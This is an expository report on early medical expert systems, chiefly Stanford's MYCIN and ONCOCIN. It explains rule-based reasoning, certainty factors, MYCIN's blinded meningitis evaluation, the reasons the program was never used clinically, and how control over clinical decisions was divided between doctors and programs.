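# Medical expert systems and decision control: the doctor's judgement and the computer's advice

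## What a medical expert system is and what it means to control a decision

A medical expert system is a computer program that applies stored specialist knowledge to the facts of one patient's case and gives advice on diagnosis or treatment. Research groups, mostly at American universities, built the first of these programs in the 1970s. Some of the programs did about as well as specialists in tests, but doctors hardly used them, and researchers have disagreed about why. Some researchers blame the programs' reasoning, and others blame the work of typing in the data. Still others point to control, meaning who decides in a given case which facts matter, what the patient's problem is and what to do about it.

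### The parts of an expert system

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) defines an expert system using the example of MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on antibiotics. An expert system must offer expert-level solutions to complex problems, be understandable, and take in new knowledge easily. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the facts and associations of the subject, and an inference engine, the program that draws conclusions from them. A user interface connects both to the doctor, who enters a case and receives advice and an explanation. The separation of knowledge from reasoning was the central idea of the design, because it let specialists add or correct medical knowledge without anyone rewriting the program.

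In MYCIN and the programs modelled on it, the knowledge base consists mostly of if-then rules. A rule has the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true." This format can hold very different kinds of knowledge. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), gives examples. One rule may record a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness), another a statistical correlation (outbreaks of meningococcal meningitis are associated with crowded living conditions), and another a rule of thumb (in children, drugs given by mouth are less reliable than injections). MYCIN generally did not distinguish among them.

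Other programs store disease profiles instead of rules. As Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), each profile lists the findings associated with a disease. Each finding has one number for how often it occurs in that disease and another for how strongly it should raise suspicion of the disease. A further weight reflects the finding's clinical importance, so a high fever counts for more than low back pain. The program compares the patient's findings with the profiles and ranks the possible diseases by score.

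A program can apply rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known data and draws the conclusions that follow. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal. Suppose the goal is to recommend a treatment, and a rule makes treatment depend on the presence of a harmful organism. The program then looks for rules that conclude something about organisms and checks their conditions in turn, some of which depend on further rules. When it reaches a condition that no rule can settle, such as a laboratory result or something the doctor saw at the bedside, it displays a question. Every question therefore comes from a rule, and the order of the questions depends on how the rules link together.

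### What a consultation looked like

The first grant application for MYCIN, from October 1973, which Buchanan and Shortliffe reprint in part, proposed that laboratories would supply some of the data and the doctor would enter direct observations "in response to computer-generated questions". In practice, the doctor typed short answers to some 50 or 60 questions at a terminal before receiving a recommendation, and the number of questions rose as the knowledge base grew. This is the consultation model, in which the doctor supplies data and the program returns a finished answer. A 2025 review, *Applications of machine learning and deep learning in musculoskeletal medicine*, still illustrates the typical use of a medical expert system with a series of questions about the patient's sex and age, the number of days in hospital, the number of staff who had contact with the patient and so on, each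 answered with one word or number.

The doctor could also question the program. When it asked for information, the doctor could ask "why", and the program displayed the rule behind the request. Asking "why" again displayed the next rule in the chain. Asking "how" showed how the program had established a fact. Buchanan and Shortliffe had assumed from the start that physicians would not take advice from a source they could not examine.

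A doctor using MYCIN could not volunteer a fact. Even a doctor who knew that a result not yet requested would make the current questions pointless had to keep answering until the program asked for it. The restriction had a sound engineering reason, because a program that chose the question could match a short reply against the few answers that made sense at that point. When the Stanford group experimented with free descriptions of a patient, the facts the program picked out were largely correct, but it missed many. Buchanan and Shortliffe add that volunteered information was logically unnecessary, since MYCIN eventually asked every question its rules treated as relevant. That is true, but it means the consultation depended on whether the people who wrote the rules had foreseen what would be relevant to the patient.

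### Why medicine came early, and the verdict of 1987

Medicine attracted this research for practical reasons first. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, look back from the 1990s at the hopes of twenty years before. People then expected a severe shortage of well-trained doctors. They wanted to bring expertise to areas that had little of it, and medical information was growing faster than physicians could absorb it. (By the time of the retrospect, the two authors remark, the talk was of a glut of doctors.)

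Medicine also suited rule-based programs. Few medical problems have a practical procedure that guarantees a correct answer, so doctors use judgmental rules and associations drawn only from experience alongside the settled facts of physiology. Such rules and associations are easy to write in if-then form. Buchanan and Shortliffe point out that Babylonian scribes had written and catalogued medical rules in this form by about 650 BC. Researchers in the 1960s had tried more mathematical methods (flow charts, Boolean algebra and decision analysis), but Schwartz and colleagues judged that each had little or no practical value outside extremely narrow fields. In the early 1970s, researchers turned their attention to how experienced clinicians actually solve problems.

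In a review that the journal received in December 1978, Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, of a US Navy medical laboratory, listed 58 computer-aided diagnosis systems that had been tested empirically. Their count covers diagnosis programs of all kinds, not only expert systems. Yet in March 1987 Schwartz and colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that "[f]ew, if any, programs currently have active roles as consultants to physicians."

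The three who made this judgement had worked on such programs themselves, though their article gives no count of installations or users. Others who knew the field had much the same impression. Shortliffe (1986), in *Medical Expert Systems*, described medical packages as generally unavailable from the young AI industry, and Szolovits and Pauker still called the use of such systems "minuscule" in the 1990s. The main qualification came from Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. He agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but thought the statement misleading because diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous. The three themselves allowed for a few limited applications in their 1987 article, such as the evaluation of lung-function tests. Their verdict is therefore best read as applying only to programs meant to act as consultants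 on difficult cases, and for those it seems to have been right.

Schwartz and colleagues attributed the failure to the state of the technology. Although rules look independent, they interact in ways the people who write them do not foresee, and new rules can disrupt old ones. Programs that matched patients against disease profiles worked poorly when a disease changed over time, or when a second disease or an earlier treatment altered the clinical picture. Newer programs that reasoned about the causes of symptoms could handle more of this complexity, but they became impractically slow if they examined every case in detail. Meanwhile, rule-based programs had done well in industry, in jobs such as diagnosing faults on telephone lines and configuring computers. These jobs cover a limited field, and a missed fault does less harm than a missed diagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

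Szolovits and Pauker later paid more attention to the doctor's daily work. They thought that perhaps the greatest limitation of the programs was that they had no convenient access to clinical data and did not fit into the doctor's routine. Clinicians had to type in each patient's details by hand, usually in a different format for each program.

Both explanations have merit, but neither fully settles the matter. Technical weakness is a good reason not to rely on a program that covers all of internal medicine, but it explains less well why a narrow program with good test results, such as MYCIN, was never used on the wards. Better links to hospital records would have saved a lot of typing, but the program would still have directed the reasoning.

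### Formal authority and practical control

In this report, decision control means the power to settle, in a given case, which facts count, what the problem is and what to do. It includes both formal authority and practical control. Formal authority is the doctor's recognised right to accept or reject advice. The designers of these programs assumed that doctors had this right. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that a program, like any consultant, must justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient. Practical control means directing the reasoning that leads to the decision, whether or not one has formal authority.

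A doctor can have the final say over a decision without controlling the reasoning behind the advice she receives. She might consult a program about a patient with a fever, answer fifty questions and receive the name of a drug. Nobody disputes her right to reject it, but she did not choose the questions. Her main worry may be that this patient gave up his last course of tablets halfway because he could not afford them. If no question touches on that, it has played no part in the advice. She can still overrule the program, but she first has to suspect that something is missing, and then she has to do all the reasoning herself.

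The Stanford group modelled MYCIN's questions on those of a human consultant, but a doctor can interrupt a colleague. Buchanan and Shortliffe concluded that clinicians would rather phone a specialist and talk the case over than type answers to a long list of questions. They also wrote that, from the users' point of view, MYCIN was "often too fully in control of the dialogue": users wanted to steer the line of reasoning and direct the program to a few salient facts from the beginning. Because Buchanan and Shortliffe helped build the program, their 1984 account is fairly strong evidence that MYCIN's control of the dialogue was a real problem, but not that it was what kept doctors away, since they criticised the typing in the same pages.

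Practical control by a program does not necessarily make decisions worse. A fixed series of questions may reveal a fact that a tired doctor would have missed, and a doctor without that constraint may pursue the wrong line of inquiry.

B. Lipscombe's 1989 explanation centred on control. Lipscombe argued that most medical expert systems gave the doctor a limited role and took practical control of decisions, even though a rule base cannot work out what its knowledge means in each situation, as people do. Lipscombe proposed returning control to the doctor through programs that help to examine a problem instead of producing the answer. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, also argued that the early developers' ambitious model had contributed to the systems' lack of widespread use.

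### Six questions for every case

"Control" is too broad a term for comparing programs that differ in age, purpose and design, and six narrower questions make the comparison easier. These questions were written for this report and do not come from Lipscombe or the programs' designers.

1. Who starts the consultation? A doctor who has to go to a terminal and ask for advice can also decide not to. A program that monitors prescriptions or laboratory results can put advice in front of a doctor who never asked for any.

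2. Who chooses the facts that enter? In a backward-chaining program the rules determine what the doctor has to supply. The vocabulary of the knowledge base sets an outer limit as well. Buchanan and Shortliffe note that the method suits problems with a bounded vocabulary, and a circumstance for which that vocabulary has no term cannot enter at all. If the program takes its data straight from hospital records, much depends on what those records contain.

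3. Who steers the reasoning? This covers the order in which possibilities come up and the point at which someone, or something, drops a line of inquiry. A doctor who can ask why a question has appeared can see part of the reasoning, but cannot thereby redirect it.

4. Who puts forward the first plan? A doctor who receives a finished recommendation is in a different position from one who has already committed to a plan and then receives comments on it. The second arrangement also asks less of the program: Schwartz and colleagues thought it far easier for a program to check a physician's plan than to construct one.

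5. Who can change it, and at what effort? An override, that is, a doctor's decision to reject or change what the program advises, may take one keystroke or a good deal of work, and a right that costs a lot of time may see little use. Changing the rule behind the bad advice is harder again. In the arrangement that Buchanan and Shortliffe describe, engineers help experts to build a system that other people later use, so a doctor at the terminal who spots a faulty rule has to get someone else to mend it.

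6. Who answers for the result? In the consultation model it is the treating doctor. Buchanan and Shortliffe mention that physicians were sensitive to legal guidelines against prescribing a drug without understanding why, or whether, it is appropriate. A doctor may thus have to answer for a decision after a program has selected the facts, directed the reasoning and proposed the treatment.

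## MYCIN: antibiotic advice that never reached routine use

MYCIN began as a plan for a program that would check prescriptions. In the early 1970s Stanley Cohen, head of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, was working on MEDIPHOR, a system that warned of harmful drug interactions. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, joined him, and the three began to discuss a similar monitor that would warn doctors about unsuitable antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains why they chose an interactive program instead. A monitor would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers, which served the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. It would also have needed an expert's knowledge of antibiotics, and a program with that knowledge could just as well advise a doctor who typed in the data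 by hand. The interactive program appealed to the group partly because it let them postpone linking the three computers.

The consultation model was therefore partly the result of a wiring problem. A monitor would have left the first plan to the doctor and commented only when a prescription looked wrong, whereas the consultation program collected facts from the doctor and produced the plan itself.

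The group had good reason to think that doctors needed help. In a 1972 study cited by Buchanan and Shortliffe, Roberts and Visconti examined 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital. Of these patients, 340 received antimicrobial drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of those treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational.

### From the goal to the prescription

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, divides MYCIN's task into four decisions: which organisms, if any, are causing significant disease, what those organisms probably are, which drugs might work against them, and which drug or combination is best. The second is often the hardest, because a laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify an organism and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. The doctor has to act on early clues such as the shape of the bacteria and how they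 take up a stain.

One rule, which Shortliffe calls the goal rule, combines the four decisions. Under this rule, if some organism requires treatment and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has yet revealed, the program lists the drugs that may work and chooses the best. Otherwise, it tells the doctor that the patient needs no treatment. A consultation is the attempt to apply this rule to one patient.

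The search runs backwards from there. To find out whether an organism requires treatment, the program looks up the rules that can decide this. One of them makes treatment depend on whether the organism is associated with significant disease. Five further rules concern significance, and one of those treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can work out where the sample was taken, so the program asks the doctor at the terminal. It uses the answer to test the rule about sterile sites, then the rule above it, and so on back up to the goal. If the answer makes a condition false, the program drops that rule and skips the questions its remaining conditions would have required.

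MYCIN prompted the doctor for a laboratory result straight away and used its rules only if the doctor did not know the result. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant or whether an earlier drug had worked, it applied its rules first and prompted the doctor only if the rules were inadequate. Shortliffe wrote that one aim of future work was to add enough rules to make these questions of judgement unnecessary. As rules were added, the program would need fewer of the doctor's judgements, but it would still need the doctor's observations.

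*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (Van Melle, 1978) prints parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The program prompts the doctor for the man's name, sex and age, then for the source and date of the blood culture. The doctor does not yet know what the organism is but reports that it is rod-shaped and gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard laboratory stain. Later questions cover how the organism entered the blood (probably from the gut, the doctor answers) and whether the man has burns, weakened defences against infection or a fever. The program then lists four likely identities for the organism, including *E. coli*. After a few more questions about possible treatments, it recommends gentamicin, a single drug that covers all four, at 119 milligrams every eight hours for ten days, with a note to modify the dose in kidney failure.

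### How MYCIN weighed uncertain evidence

Few of the rules behind such advice hold without exception. Van Melle gives a typical one: if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. The program treats a conclusion as certain at +1 and as disproved at −1. Zero means that there is no evidence or that the evidence on both sides balances. Experts supplied the factors for the rules. Doctors could also attach one to an answer, as the doctor in van Melle's example did when he named the gut as the probable point of entry.

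To calculate the certainty of a conclusion, the program takes the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions and multiplies it by the rule's factor. In Shortliffe's example, a rule has a factor of 0.8 and three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The lowest is 0.6, so the conclusion receives a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The second step applies when several rules support the same conclusion. If one rule gives it a certainty of X and another a certainty of Y, both positive, the combined value is X + Y × (1 − X). For example, if the conditions of the *Bacteroides* rule hold with full certainty and another rule gives the same identification a certainty of 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order of the rules does not affect the result, and the total cannot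 exceed 1 however much supporting evidence is added.

The Stanford group had first tried to treat these numbers as probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book, recounts that they started from Bayes' theorem, the usual way of combining evidence in medical diagnosis programs, and gradually stopped treating the numbers purely as probabilities. Their substitute spread well beyond medicine and, according to Heckerman in *The Certainty Factor Model*, became the standard way of managing uncertainty in rule-based systems.

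After listing the likely organisms, MYCIN ranked drugs by how often they had worked in laboratory tests against the same kinds of bacteria from Stanford patients. It then checked the leading candidates against the patient's allergies, age and other reasons for caution, and looked for the fewest drugs that would cover all of the organisms. If the doctor had already started a drug that might work, the program accepted it, even if it would have ranked another drug first. Shortliffe modelled this on how human consultants behaved.

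### Why the program asked and the doctor answered

Doctors could not volunteer facts to MYCIN because its developers wanted to avoid the problem of understanding unrestricted English. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe write that they expected this problem to slow down the rest of their research, and that the wish to avoid free text accounts "in large part" for the choice of backward chaining. If a doctor could open the consultation by describing the patient, the program would have to interpret the description before it could apply any rules. A program that asked specific questions needed only short replies.

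They also acknowledge that the choice was poor from the user's point of view, and ironic, since they had made it to spare doctors the annoyance of a program that misunderstood them. Alain Bonnet, a French researcher who visited the group in the mid-1970s, built an addition called BAOBAB to accept a description of the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough to go into MYCIN.

The order of the questions also caused trouble, because it depended on the largely arbitrary order in which the program tried its rules. Shortliffe found that physicians were annoyed when the basic questions did not come first, so he made the program ask a few standard questions as soon as a new culture or organism came up, before returning to the arbitrary order.

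Doctors had some ways to intervene. They could answer "unknown", give several answers with different degrees of certainty, change an earlier answer, or stop. They could also ask why the program was asking a question. Van Melle shows a doctor doing this when the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The program replies that the answer will help determine whether the organism is a contaminant. When the doctor asks why that matters, the program displays the rule that links contamination to significant disease, and when the doctor asks again, it displays the rule that links significant disease to the need for treatment. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that such explanations consisted entirely of rules and goals. MYCIN stored no justification for its rules, so a doctor who doubted that adding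 penicillinase had anything to do with contamination could learn only that a rule connected the two.

All these options applied to questions the program had already chosen. In 1975 it could record 65 kinds of fact about patients, cultures, organisms, drugs and operations. Shortliffe remarked that these would describe a patient completely if they included everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

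### The blinded test

The group's evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and the specialists disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) therefore used a blinded comparison on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause.

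A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. A detailed written summary of each case covered the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course up to the start of treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN on these summaries without altering the program. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a senior research fellow in the field, a senior resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a senior medical student. All eight could take as long as they liked and use any reference books. The treatment each patient had actually received at the county hospital made a tenth set of prescriptions.

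Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on the treatment of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The evaluators saw the prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each evaluator first wrote down their own treatment, then classed every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. With ten prescribers and ten cases, the eight evaluators made 800 assessments.

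| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable alternative" (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
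| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, against 65% for MYCIN. The evaluators disagreed too much for anyone to score near 100%, so MYCIN's score does not mean that a third of its prescriptions were wrong. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as did four of the evaluators. The other four used penicillin with a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

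MYCIN also avoided prescribing unnecessary drugs. The doctors who had treated the patients at the county hospital never missed a treatable organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together, but that group included a student and a resident who scored far below the rest. MYCIN led the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The test supports the claim that the program performed at the level of specialists, but provides little evidence that it was better than they were.

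The researchers acknowledged that ten cases is a small number, but said that several hundred others had confirmed the program's competence. They had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so the scores do not show how well the program would have done with typical patients. The study did not follow any patients treated on MYCIN's advice, and it left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and what its legal status would be.

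The use of written summaries also limits what the experiment can show, and this limit matters more for decision control. Someone had already examined each patient, decided what was worth recording and written the summary that MYCIN and the human prescribers all started from. The experiment therefore compared how well they chose drugs from given facts. It could not show what would happen if a doctor with a patient in the next room had to supply the facts in the order that MYCIN requested them. It also did not test a doctor and the program working together, when the doctor might have ignored good advice or accepted bad advice.

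### Why the builders kept it off the wards

Active work on MYCIN had stopped by the time this evaluation appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. From late 1978 the program stayed on a Stanford research computer for demonstrations and student projects. Doctors never had the chance to accept or reject it in daily practice. Buchanan and Shortliffe say they could have tested it clinically with relatively little extra effort but decided not to, because they "knew the program was likely to be unacceptable" for mundane reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

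One reason was that doctors did not feel they needed MYCIN. Studies such as Roberts and Visconti's had shown widespread misuse of antibiotics, but most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose them, and satisfied doctors had little reason to look for a terminal.

Using MYCIN also took a good deal of extra work. The doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When many people were using the research machine, there were irritating pauses between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The group considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory computers but decided against it because they lacked the resources and the research machine could not have given doctors a reliable service anyway. Moving MYCIN to its own computer would have required either a very large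 machine for the time or a rewrite of the program, and nobody in the group wanted to take that on.

The project was also short of staff, money and interest. MYCIN needed more knowledge about other kinds of infection just as two of its medical experts, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. Funding for this expansion was hard to find once the program was large and competent. The researchers had identified weaknesses in its design and preferred to tackle them in new systems. They acknowledged their "lack of enthusiasm for implementation studies".

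The knowledge base then aged quickly. Within five years a new generation of cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and nobody had updated the rules. Yu and colleagues had rightly attributed the program's good results partly to its knowledge being up to date at the time. In one case the recommended dose had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Keeping the rules current required constant work by people who knew the field, which a hospital would have had to fund every year. The ageing cannot explain why the group shelved MYCIN in 1978, since it mostly happened afterwards.

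Buchanan and Shortliffe's account is first-hand and does not flatter them, but it describes what they expected doctors to do. Hardly any doctors had the chance to react to MYCIN, so its non-use is weak evidence about how doctors react to a program that controls the dialogue.

### Rules that depend on one another

MYCIN's design was supposed to make upkeep easy. Van Melle wrote that people could add, delete or change rules without drastically affecting the program's performance, because each rule was a self-contained piece of medical knowledge. By 1978 the original 200 rules had grown to almost 500.

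Shortliffe's own description contains exceptions. One expert told the group that he would ask about a certain kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and that finding the lesions would then strengthen his suspicion. The program had to try all the ordinary rules about the organism's identity before it used a rule that expressed this, so the programmers added a mechanism to delay the rule. They needed another mechanism to prevent loops, in which two rules depend on each other. The order of conditions within a rule also mattered, because if an early condition was false, the program could skip the questions it would have asked the doctor about later ones. In each case, part of the expert's method was in the arrangement of the rules and not in the medical content of any one rule.

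William Clancey, who worked on a program to teach students from MYCIN's rules, concluded from such cases in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that the structure and strategy behind a system's rules, and the medical knowledge that supports them, should be made explicit if people are to understand and modify the system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz and colleagues attributed the unforeseen interactions between rules to the lack of an explicit overall strategy for diagnosis. They thought that rules capture the surface of what experts do but not their reasons for doing it.

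The formula for combining certainty factors treats two rules as separate pieces of evidence. If both rest on the same fact, such as a fever that one rule uses directly and the other uses through an intermediate conclusion, the formula counts that fact twice. Rules with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4 still combine to give 0.76, although the second may have added nothing. Someone writing a new rule can avoid this only by knowing what the existing rules already take into account. Shortliffe himself later examined the method's limits with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They recommended belief networks, which are based on probability theory, and argued that these overcome many of the limits.

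The criticism does little to explain why nobody used MYCIN. The program did well on meningitis with several hundred rules, and Schwartz and colleagues give no measurements showing that a rule base got worse as it grew. The difficulty would have mattered more later, when the program had to cover the other infections doctors see on a ward. Buchanan and Shortliffe named that extension as one of the barriers to use, but they attributed the obstacle to staff and funding.

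### What doctors asked for

The Stanford group had long believed that doctors rejected earlier advice programs, especially purely statistical ones, because the programs could not explain their advice, but they had no data to prove it. They got a chance to collect some in August 1980, when Stanford held a two-day tutorial on artificial intelligence in medicine for local physicians. Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology, helped design a questionnaire for the attendees and for a comparison group of doctors from the surrounding community. It covered which uses of computers doctors would accept, how they expected consultation programs to affect medicine, and what abilities they would demand of such a program.

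*An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reported that doctors judged the ability to explain its reasoning to be the most important requirement for an advice program. Their answers also showed that easy access and ease of use were important. The Stanford group took the finding about explanation as support for continuing its research on the subject.

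Most of the survey's respondents had presumably never used the kind of program they were asked about, and those who attended the two-day tutorial were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The comparison group partly corrects for the difference in interest, but not for the lack of experience. MYCIN also complicates the result, because its builders expected doctors to refuse it even though it could explain its reasoning better than most programs of the time. Explanation may be necessary for acceptance, but in the builders' judgement it was not sufficient. Doctors might also mean more by "explain" than MYCIN could deliver, such as a reason to believe the rule itself.

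### How far the practical causes go

Practical causes are enough to explain why MYCIN in particular stayed in the laboratory, without appeal to a theory of knowledge. Most doctors were busy and had no strong motive to spend up to an hour at a terminal copying out results that another computer already held. The program was shelved because there was no staff to extend it and no money to maintain it.

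Some of these causes, however, are hard to separate from control. The sessions were long partly because the machine was slow, but also because the program worked through its own list of questions and the doctor could not go straight to the point. A faster computer would have removed the pauses, and a link to the laboratory would have removed many of the questions, but the doctor still could not have begun by saying what seemed important about the patient. BAOBAB's failure suggests that the group could not have made this possible in the 1970s. Testing the effect of control by itself would require a program that was quick, connected to the records and up to date, but still directed the reasoning. MYCIN was neither quick nor connected to the records, and its knowledge stayed current only while the group kept working on it. The group's next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer treatment,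 does not provide this test either, because its designers made it faster and gave doctors more control at the same time.

Lipscombe's theory is that people construct knowledge in the situation where they use it, which a rule base cannot do. Even if all the practical faults were repaired, the theory would predict errors or rejection in cases where an important circumstance was not among the program's 65 kinds of fact, or where a fact meant something unusual for that patient. The meningitis test could not easily reveal such errors, because the evaluators judged each prescription against the same written summary that MYCIN had received and could not see anything it left out.

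## ONCOCIN: cancer treatment plans inside a working clinic

After MYCIN, the Stanford group looked for a medical problem that would avoid the practical obstacles that project had met. The group chose cancer chemotherapy, and in May 1981 doctors at Stanford's oncology clinic began using the resulting program, ONCOCIN, during patients' visits. ONCOCIN is therefore better evidence than MYCIN of how doctors react to a program that proposes treatment.

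### Treatment by protocol

Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that nobody knew the best treatment for most cancers, so cancer centres ran many experiments comparing treatments. Each experiment follows a protocol, a document often 40 to 60 pages long that sets out the treatments and the data doctors must collect. Patients who meet the entry conditions receive one of the treatments at random. A treatment may involve eight to ten drugs, given together or in sequence, and sometimes surgery or radiation.

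A large centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use, and a single doctor's patients could be on any of them. The clinic tried to keep copies at hand, but on a busy day doctors often relied on memory for doses and tests. Shortliffe and colleagues say that some patients suffered avoidable side effects or received too little treatment as a result, and that the data for the trials were not always complete. They give no figures for how often this happened.

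The field appealed to the builders for several reasons. Much of the knowledge was already in writing, whereas for MYCIN they had drawn it out of specialists case by case. The protocol for oat cell carcinoma of the lung, the most complex at Stanford, took only a month to turn into rules. Doctors also had to complete a paper form, the flow sheet, at each visit, so a program could take over an existing task instead of adding a new one. The group could also postpone some hard research problems. For example, it left out certainty factors because the first protocols did not need them.

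Other cancer centres were building similar programs without artificial intelligence methods. Shortliffe and colleagues agreed that protocols are largely algorithmic, meaning most of their instructions can be followed step by step. They wanted rules mainly to handle the unusual cases that protocols leave open, and also because rules are easier to change and explain.

Design work began in July 1979 and involved 29 people, including clinicians, statisticians and computer scientists. Early on, they studied how information moved through the clinic. Programmers then showed mock-ups of the screen to people with little or no computer experience and revised them until everyone was satisfied. Meanwhile, the group used MYCIN's old question-and-answer software to build and test the rules, although they knew it would be too slow for a busy clinic.

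### One visit to the clinic

On the morning of a clinic day, ONCOCIN printed a summary sheet for each scheduled patient whose protocol it covered. The sheet went with the patient's chart and reminded the doctor of the diagnosis and stage of the disease, the chemotherapy due, and any recent side effects or abnormal test results.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes how the doctor then examined the patient and went to a terminal in a central part of the clinic. The screen imitated the paper flow sheet, with columns for past visits and a column on the right for the current one. The doctor filled in this column using a special 21-key pad. The number keys were laid out like those on a push-button telephone, and other keys had labels such as "Next Blank" and "Jump Ahead".

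Two programs ran side by side. The Interviewer managed the screen and passed the relevant entries to the Reasoner, which applied the rules. The Reasoner combined the new data with the patient's history and treatment protocol while the doctor was still typing, and usually had a treatment plan ready by the time the doctor finished. The recommended treatment appeared in the right-hand column. When the doctor moved the cursor to a drug dose, a brief justification for it appeared elsewhere on the screen.

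The doctor could accept or change the plan, and could also adjust the laboratory tests and X-rays that ONCOCIN suggested. The program recorded changes to its recommendations. A printer near the terminal produced a progress note for the doctor to check, sign and put in the hospital chart. A second printer, at the front desk, produced a list of the tests to order and the date of the next appointment.

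All this took five to seven minutes at the terminal, far less than a MYCIN consultation. Doctors could use the system on their own after 30 minutes of training.

Doctors could also enter data in any order, change earlier answers, and leave most fields blank. They had to fill in only the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation therapy, which are central to choosing a treatment. Because every fact had its own labelled place on the form, doctors could volunteer facts without the program having to interpret free text, the problem that had ruled this out in MYCIN.

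### How ONCOCIN worked out a dose

ONCOCIN's rules have the same if-then form as MYCIN's, but separate lists of steps, called control blocks, set the order of work. The control block for advice works out a drug treatment, chooses the tests, looks for other suggestions about the patient and decides when the next visit should be. Another control block covers the dose of a single drug. The program first finds the "attenuated" dose, the dose after any reduction the patient's condition requires. It then determines the units, the maximum dose, how to give the drug and for how many days, and finally calculates the amount from the patient's body surface area. Clancey had criticised MYCIN because part of the expert's method was hidden in the way its rules were arranged. In ONCOCIN, people could read and change the order of the steps separately from the medical rules.

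Shortliffe and colleagues print two rules for calculating the attenuated dose. Rule 78 applies when blood counts are low enough to require a reduction and no other method has produced a dose. It adjusts the previous dose by the "minimum" of two adjustments, one for low white cells and one for low platelets. The other rule expresses an adjustment as the percentage of the previous dose that the patient should receive. If Rule 78 also uses percentages in this way, the minimum is the more cautious adjustment because it gives the lower dose.

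Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's previous dose was 100 milligrams of a drug per square metre of body surface. Today's white cell count would allow 75% of that dose, but the platelet count would allow only 50%. The lower percentage applies, so the new dose is 50 milligrams per square metre. A patient with a body surface of 1.8 square metres would receive 50 × 1.8 = 90 milligrams, provided this is below the maximum.

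The other rule, Rule 75, concerns two drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease. When a patient restarts treatment after an aborted cycle and the blood counts do not call for a reduction, the rule still sets the dose at 75% of the previous one. For the same invented patient, that would reduce the dose from 180 milligrams to 135. A doctor who looked only at the day's blood counts might well have given the full 180. ONCOCIN's main purpose was to remind doctors of details like this.

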